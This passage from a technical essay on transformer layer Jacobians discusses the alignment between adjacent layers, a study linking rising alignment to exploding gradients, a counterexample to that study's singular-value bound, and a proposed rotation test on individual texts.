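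Shared directions between the partial products and the full product are therefore weak evidence that alignment caused the low rank. But the theorem doesn't explain block coupling, because Aubry and colleagues compared the Jacobians of single blocks.

### Rising alignment before training fails

Strong alignment between adjacent layers may be incompatible with stable training. *MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied a small language model with 24 layers and 5 million parameters whose training failed reproducibly. Around step 20,000, the stable rank of the weight matrices in its early layers fell sharply. The alignment between adjacent layers' Jacobians rose, and the gradients then exploded. Alignment here is the absolute cosine between one layer's top output direction and the next layer's top input direction, which is more sensitive to a single dominant direction than an average over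 64 directions.

They explain the explosion with a lower bound on the largest singular value of the full Jacobian. If every layer's largest singular value is at least M and every alignment is at least a, the bound is

(aM)ᴸ / a.

When aM exceeds 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth. With M = 2 and 24 layers, an alignment of a = 0.6 gives a bound of about 132.

The bound is correct for two layers, and for any number of layers if each Jacobian has rank one. Otherwise, it can fail for three layers, because the middle layer's weaker directions can cancel its strongest. Suppose the middle layer multiplies two coordinates by 2 and 1.8, the first layer writes only along (1, 1), and the third reads only along (1, −1), with M = 2 for both. Each alignment is 0.71, so the bound is 4, but the product's largest singular value is only 0.4. Ren and colleagues report that the bound closely tracked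 the actual gradients, which would make sense if one direction dominated each layer.

The MSign optimizer periodically makes all the nonzero singular values of selected weight matrices equal while preserving each matrix's overall magnitude. It prevented failure in four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters. In the two smallest, it worked when applied only to the attention matrices but not when applied only to the feedforward matrices.

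This is good evidence that uneven attention weights contributed to the failures. It doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because equalizing the singular values also lowers the largest one. Ren and colleagues present their mechanism as sufficient but not necessary for failure. The runs also provide little evidence about models that train successfully. If strong alignment tends to make training fail, those models should have little of it between neighbouring layers, as Llama does.

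### A rotation test on individual texts

The random-direction control needs repeating on individual texts, with the other tokens present and all singular values retained. For each text, researchers would calculate the same-token Jacobian of every block at the activations the text produces. They would multiply these matrices once as they are and again with a random rotation between each pair of neighbours. If the two products had similar effective ranks, the uneven singular values within each block would be enough to explain the low rank. If the rotations raised the rank greatly, the low rank would depend on how the blocks' directions line up.

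Multiplying the Jacobians in shuffled order would then show which kind of alignment lowers the rank. Shuffling preserves directions that all blocks share but breaks any special match between a block and the next one. If only the rotations raised the rank, the cause would be directions common to many blocks, as block coupling suggests. If shuffling raised it just as much, the cause would be a match between particular neighbours. Moving a single rotation from one depth to the next would also show where in the network the alignment has the most effect.
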